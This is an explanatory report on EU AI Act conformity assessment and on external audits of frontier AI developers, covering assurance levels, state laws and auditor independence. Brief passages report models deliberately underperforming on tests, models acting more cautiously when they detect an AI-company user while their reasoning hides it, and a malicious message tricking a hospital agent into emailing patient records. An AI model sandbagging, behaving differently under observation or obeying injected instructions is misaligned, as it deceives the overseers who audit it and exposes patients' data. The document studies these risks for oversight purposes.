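In the first procedure, called internal control, the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

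In the second procedure, a notified body does the assessment. This is an independent organisation approved by a national authority. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and has much better access than a customer would. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) lists access to the datasets, demands for further evidence, access to the model and possible retraining as parts of this assessment. The body can access the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

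| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including credit and employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

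Most of the uses in Annex III therefore need no outside assessment before launch. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, once a system passes its assessment, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system is built on someone else's model, an update to that model could count as a substantial modification, so the provider needs to know which version it is running.

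### The position in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to supervise the rules.

Most of these duties do not apply to a system that reaches the market before the start date that applies to it, until its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model and type, so a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

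*Harmonised standards* are technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. Companies don't have to follow them, but one that does gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and that they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

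One standard, EN 18286, is now finished. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. The other standards were still in development that month, so a provider can get a presumption of conformity for its procedures but not yet for its accuracy, data or risk management. If the duties applied today, a provider of biometric software would need a notified body, because no standard covers the requirements it would have to meet.

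Other parts of the Act already apply. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency rules in Article 50 also started in August 2026, so people must normally be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Systems on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

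### What the developer of a general-purpose model must disclose

Article 53 requires different documents for different readers.

The fullest version of the documentation is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, it covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and the provider must hand it over on request. It includes the main design choices, what the training was meant to optimise, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used.

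Companies that build on the model (downstream providers) get a shorter version of the documentation. The minimum list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* includes a general description of the model, its size, licence, acceptable uses, input limits, and the type and origin of its training data. The documents must also give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. But the minimum list doesn't include test results, so a bank could receive everything on it without learning how often the model misreads a table.

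The provider must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. For text collected from the web, larger companies must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could use this list to find out whether a developer had copied its website, but the list wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned pages.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the first two documents unless the model poses *systemic risk*, according to activeMind.legal's text of the article. This category covers the most capable models, and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

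#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a form that marks which details go to the authorities and which to downstream providers. Companies that sign this chapter also agree to answer downstream providers' reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

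The Commission treats the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only an actual harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office can check for itself

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand information beyond what a developer's documents contain. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also require the developer to fix problems, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for these developers as €15 million or 3%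 of worldwide turnover.

The amending regulation gave the Office stronger powers over most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. In principle, such an order could cover samples of what the graders saw during training, if the Office needed them to judge whether the product complied. These records might then reveal an error like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

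These powers could produce much better evidence than a customer can get, though an evaluation would still yield only an average error rate.

### A bank builds a loan-assessment tool

Suppose a bank rents access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool that reads loan applications, payslips and account statements, then recommends whether to lend. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, the bank is the tool's provider because it developed the tool and uses it under its own name. The bank is also the deployer. Annex III includes judging people's creditworthiness, so a new tool of this kind would be high-risk from December 2027, and the bank would assess it without a notified body. The bank's existing financial supervisor would normally oversee it.

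The bank doesn't become responsible for the general-purpose model just by fine-tuning it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* refers to Commission guidance from July 2025, which sets the threshold for responsibility at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the bank would need to train the same model on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand old loan files of 5,000 tokens each come to 0.5 billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of the amount needed.

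For its conformity assessment and later monitoring, the bank would want to know the following:

| Information | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, the lending rules and the instructions for staff | The bank |
| Test results on the bank's own applications | The bank |
| Logs, the monitoring plan and an assessment of the tool's effect on people's rights | The bank |
| The model's version, input limits and known weaknesses | The model's developer |
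| The origin of the model's training data and how the developer filtered it | The model's developer |
| Advance notice of changes to the model | The model's developer, if the contract requires it |
| Whether a particular applicant would have repaid | Neither |
| Whether the reasons the model writes are what led to its recommendation | Neither |

Banks must already follow detailed rules on internal governance, and complying with them counts as complying with most of Article 17. Article 10 is harder to apply because the bank has to consider bias in data it never saw. It can test whether the tool treats similar applicants differently, but it can't inspect trillions of tokens of pretraining text for the cause.

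The amended Article 25 helps the bank somewhat by requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that break this rule can now be fined. However, the parties still have to agree on what the provider needs, and a bank may have little bargaining power against a large developer.

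The rule is weaker if the bank turns a finished product, such as an office chatbot, into a high-risk system by adapting it. The product's original provider must also cooperate, for example by sharing documentation and known failure modes. But this duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use could be enough.

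#### The accuracy figure

Even the bank's own test results are incomplete, because they show repayment only for the people it lent to. Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 applications in a trial and recommends approving 7,000 and refusing 3,000. The bank follows every recommendation, and 350 of the borrowers later fail to repay, so 95% of the approvals were right.

Nobody knows how many of the 3,000 others would have repaid. If none of them would have, the tool was right in 9,650 cases, or 96.5%. If all of them would have, it was right in only 6,650 cases, or 66.5%. To narrow this range, the bank could lend to 200 randomly chosen people whom the tool wanted to refuse. If 120 of them repaid, about 60% of the refusals were probably mistakes, and the tool's overall accuracy was about

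(6,650 + 0.4 × 3,000) / 10,000 = 78.5%.

Article 15 doesn't specify which of these figures to declare. A bank could truthfully declare "95% of approved loans repaid", but that figure is useless to an applicant the tool has refused.

The bank could add its own output guarantees. For example, a small program could block any approval where repayments would exceed 40% of income, and the tool could pass uncertain cases to a person. The Act doesn't require either, but the bank could list both in the file as measures to reduce risk. It could then guarantee that no approval broke the 40% rule, provided the program had the correct income.

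#### The right to an explanation

Someone the bank refuses has a right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most types of high-risk system in Annex III, when a decision that relies on one seriously affects the person. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so it is unclear what use the right has before then.

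This remedy applies after the bank has made its decision. An explanation may reveal a mistake, such as the tool reading a monthly income of €2,400 as €240, and the applicant can then dispute the decision or complain to the supervising authority. But the article doesn't require the decision to be correct, and only people who ask for an explanation get one.

If the bank asks the model why it recommended a refusal, the reply, like a chain of thought, might not give the real reason. The bank would do better to base its explanation on what it can check, such as the figures the tool extracted and the lending rules that staff applied.

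### Does the Act reward paperwork?

There is a good case for not requiring guarantees of individual outputs. Such a guarantee needs a specification or a score for each answer, and no legislator could define a correct output for every area the Act covers, from exam marking to border control. A law that required guarantees would either ban most uses of language models or accept narrow guarantees that missed the main risks.

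Records are also useful when something goes wrong, as OpenAI's scan of its past training runs showed. The Act makes a named company responsible for their contents. Eduverse lists fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities misleading information, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. Locherer and colleagues are more concerned about the quality of the evidence. They write that ticking off long lists of requirements is not enough for AI systems, and that notified bodies lack accepted, systematic methods for assessing them. These criticisms are compatible, because a provider can spend heavily on meeting a long list of duties and still show little about whether its system works.

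The complaint about paperwork seems most justified for Article 15. A provider with a mediocre tool and excellent documentation could pass its own assessment, because the provider decides what level of accuracy is appropriate. Future standards could change this by requiring, for instance, an upper confidence bound on the error rate for each main group of users. Until then, the law is much more specific about how a company should organise its testing than about what results the tests should show.

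A provider can also make honest mistakes in its paperwork, as Anthropic's grading error shows. An assessor who compared a description of that training with the company's written procedures could have found a perfect match and missed the error.

Locherer and colleagues propose organising the evidence as an *assurance argument*. The provider starts with a claim, such as that the system is acceptably safe, and divides it into smaller claims until there is direct evidence for each one. It then monitors whether the claims remain true in use. In their example of a system that detects people, missing someone in five successive video frames might trigger an investigation. They wrote about safety components in machinery, which the 2026 amendments have largely moved to separate legislation, but the method isn't specific to machines. The bank could claim that at most 6% of its approved borrowers fail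 to repay, check this every quarter, and commit in advance to suspending the tool if the figure goes higher. It would need a separate claim about the people it refuses, and would have to keep lending to some of them to test it.

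## Frontier AI audits: how much outside examiners can confirm

When a provider assesses itself, as the EU AI Act usually allows, customers have to trust its account. An audit gives them the opinion of an outsider who has seen confidential records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that develop *frontier* systems, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would verify what each company says about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

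The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. False medical information counts as unintended behaviour, so the proposal covers the hospital's worry about wrong doses. But the auditor would examine how the provider manages this risk, not whether a particular answer is right.

### Four levels of assurance

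Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
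| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the internals of key models; samples of training logs and data; records of decisions | Repeats of some company tests; attempts to defeat the safeguards; interviews across departments | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All weights, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
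| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, including buildings at short notice | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The tests can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up under standard methods, but not one that takes skill to bring out. The audit may catch some honest mistakes but would miss others. Anthropic apparently didn't know that some of its graders could read Mythos Preview's reasoning, and an auditor at this level would have had little chance of finding out.

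AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They check the company's *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They also look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting and rules that staff ignore, but only in the areas the auditors sample. Suppose a company broke its release rules in 2 of 40 decisions, and the auditors examine 5 decisions at random. The chance that they miss both violations is

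(35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 76%.

At AAL-3, auditors can look at anything. They also use *compute accounting*, which compares the computing power a company has with the work in its logs. Small gaps matter. If the logs of a company with 100,000 GPUs left out 3% of one month's use, the missing GPU time would be more than 60 times what Gensyn used to train Open-1B.

A company could still deceive AAL-3 auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control to detect even well-funded cheating, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It would depend on attested hardware and cryptographic logs, like those researchers have proposed for closed models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier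 AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### How a correct audit can mislead

An audit report can be entirely accurate and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which someone treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

The auditor may have examined a different model from the one a customer uses. A provider typically runs many models, including cheaper versions, versions for particular customers and experimental versions that only its staff use. An auditor could find excellent safeguards on the provider's best-known chatbot while a hospital uses one of the provider's smaller models, which has weaker safeguards.

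The provider may also change the settings after the audit. A model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, filters and tools as well as its weights. If the provider relaxed a filter on medical questions a week later, the hospital's chatbot might start answering questions that the auditor had seen it refuse. The weights' hash would still match because the weights would be the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when they change.

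A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent one tool for reading patient records and another for sending email. Even if each tool passes its own tests, a malicious message could trick the agent into reading a record and emailing it to a stranger. Testing parts separately can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies from doing harm.

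A company may protect its product well but its training systems badly. An auditor who tests only the public service might find good access controls and careful monitoring, even though a thief could copy the weights from an internal server and run the model without any filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Even tests of the right system can mislead if the model responds differently to auditors than to patients. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised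 the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

A hospital can't order an audit of its provider, but it can ask for the report. It should check which model and settings the report covers and when the auditor did the work. If these match its own chatbot, the hospital could truthfully say, for example, that an independent auditor found at AAL-2 that the provider had followed its release rules for this model.

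### The audits so far

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their reviews were one-off, although companies often updated their systems afterwards. The reviews focused on models rather than on how companies made decisions. Some companies' safety reports did not name the evaluators.

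A few reviews went deeper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. Three contributors to their paper work at METR, so their judgement is not fully independent, but AAL-1 is a modest rating.

It is harder to say what assurance level the 2026 reviews reached, because none seems to have been published with one. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's grading error looks closest to AAL-1, since it relied partly on the company's word, but it covered one fault instead of a whole system. In the autumn, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 audits to be possible by mid-2026, but there seems to be no public sign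 of a completed one.

More audits will probably follow. In early December, the White House announced that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

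### What would the auditor check against?

An auditor needs a statement of what the company is supposed to do. Many developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

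The scores for assurance processes were particularly low, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below. These processes, which include safety cases, produce positive evidence that a model is safe when security measures and safeguards aren't enough. Seven companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its score suggests. But vague commitments are hard to audit. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing development, an auditor can't find that the company violated it. Better commitments are possible, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

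### What US law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report safety incidents, but neither requires an outside audit.

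Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

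An audit under this law is still mainly process assurance. The company sets its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could confirm full compliance with an undemanding framework. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not cover a chatbot that told a patient to take the wrong dose.

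Two other states are preparing to regulate the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California laws that start work on audit standards and create a public register of auditors. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

Congress was considering three main AI proposals in December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

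| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

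Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Approval before release gives a regulator a strong position only if it has enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which a developer could release its model if the government's evaluation missed a deadline. With too few staff, the government would miss many deadlines and the evaluation would stop very few releases. Approval is also no more reliable than the evidence behind it, which may be only average test scores.

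### Cost, secrecy and independence

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are modest for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois requirement begins. But $1 million is also the maximum fine for a first violation there, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

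Expert staff may be harder to find than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. He also argues that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, so they need access to people above all.

Companies object that auditors would see secrets worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share such information during mergers and financial audits. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They can publish a shortened report and give the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators.

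Who decides what to leave out is a harder question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of internal risk teams. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

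There is some evidence for that concern. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. Illinois law requires a company to describe and justify its redactions. But it entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so they may be unable to judge whether a cut was necessary.

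Auditors who depend on a company for income have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting fraud at Enron, an American energy company, as an example of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have only a handful of potential clients, so losing one could be very expensive. The Illinois rules on payment help, but the company still chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year.

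Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House agreement. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, however, and would gain from such a requirement.

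Government evaluators would not depend on the company for their pay. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This argument seems persuasive if the government can recruit the staff. But evaluators who work inside a company every day may grow close to its employees, whoever pays them. Edwards called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and the SAFE AI Act's embedded officials could face the same risk.

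### Liability without certification

Lawmakers can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. A victim sues after the harm, and the company pays if the court finds it responsible, so nobody has to certify the training or check an answer in advance. This liability gives the company, which knows its own system best, a reason to look for effective precautions.

Suppose a provider expects its medical chatbot to cause ten serious injuries a year, with damages of $500,000 each. A dose filter that would prevent four of them costs $1 million a year. If the provider has to pay for every injury, the filter saves it $2 million in damages and is worth buying. But if only one victim in five can prove what caused the injury and win in court, the expected saving is $400,000, and the provider would lose money by installing the filter.

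Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would instead impose a duty of care. A court would then typically ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, so training records, test results and audit reports could become evidence. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if it had been careful.

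Liability can cover harms that no legislator thought to specify, such as an injury caused by a badly written discharge letter. But it compensates victims afterwards and gives a patient no way to tell whether a particular answer is safe. It is also weaker against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover.

Insurance could link liability to audits. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, giving providers a commercial reason to accept an audit. That works only if the auditors are careful. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a federal draft from June 2026 that would have required audits twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability. Such a shield may attract more firms to auditing, but it also reduces the penalty for missing a problem. Brundage and colleagues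 would protect auditors only if they act in good faith and follow established best practice.
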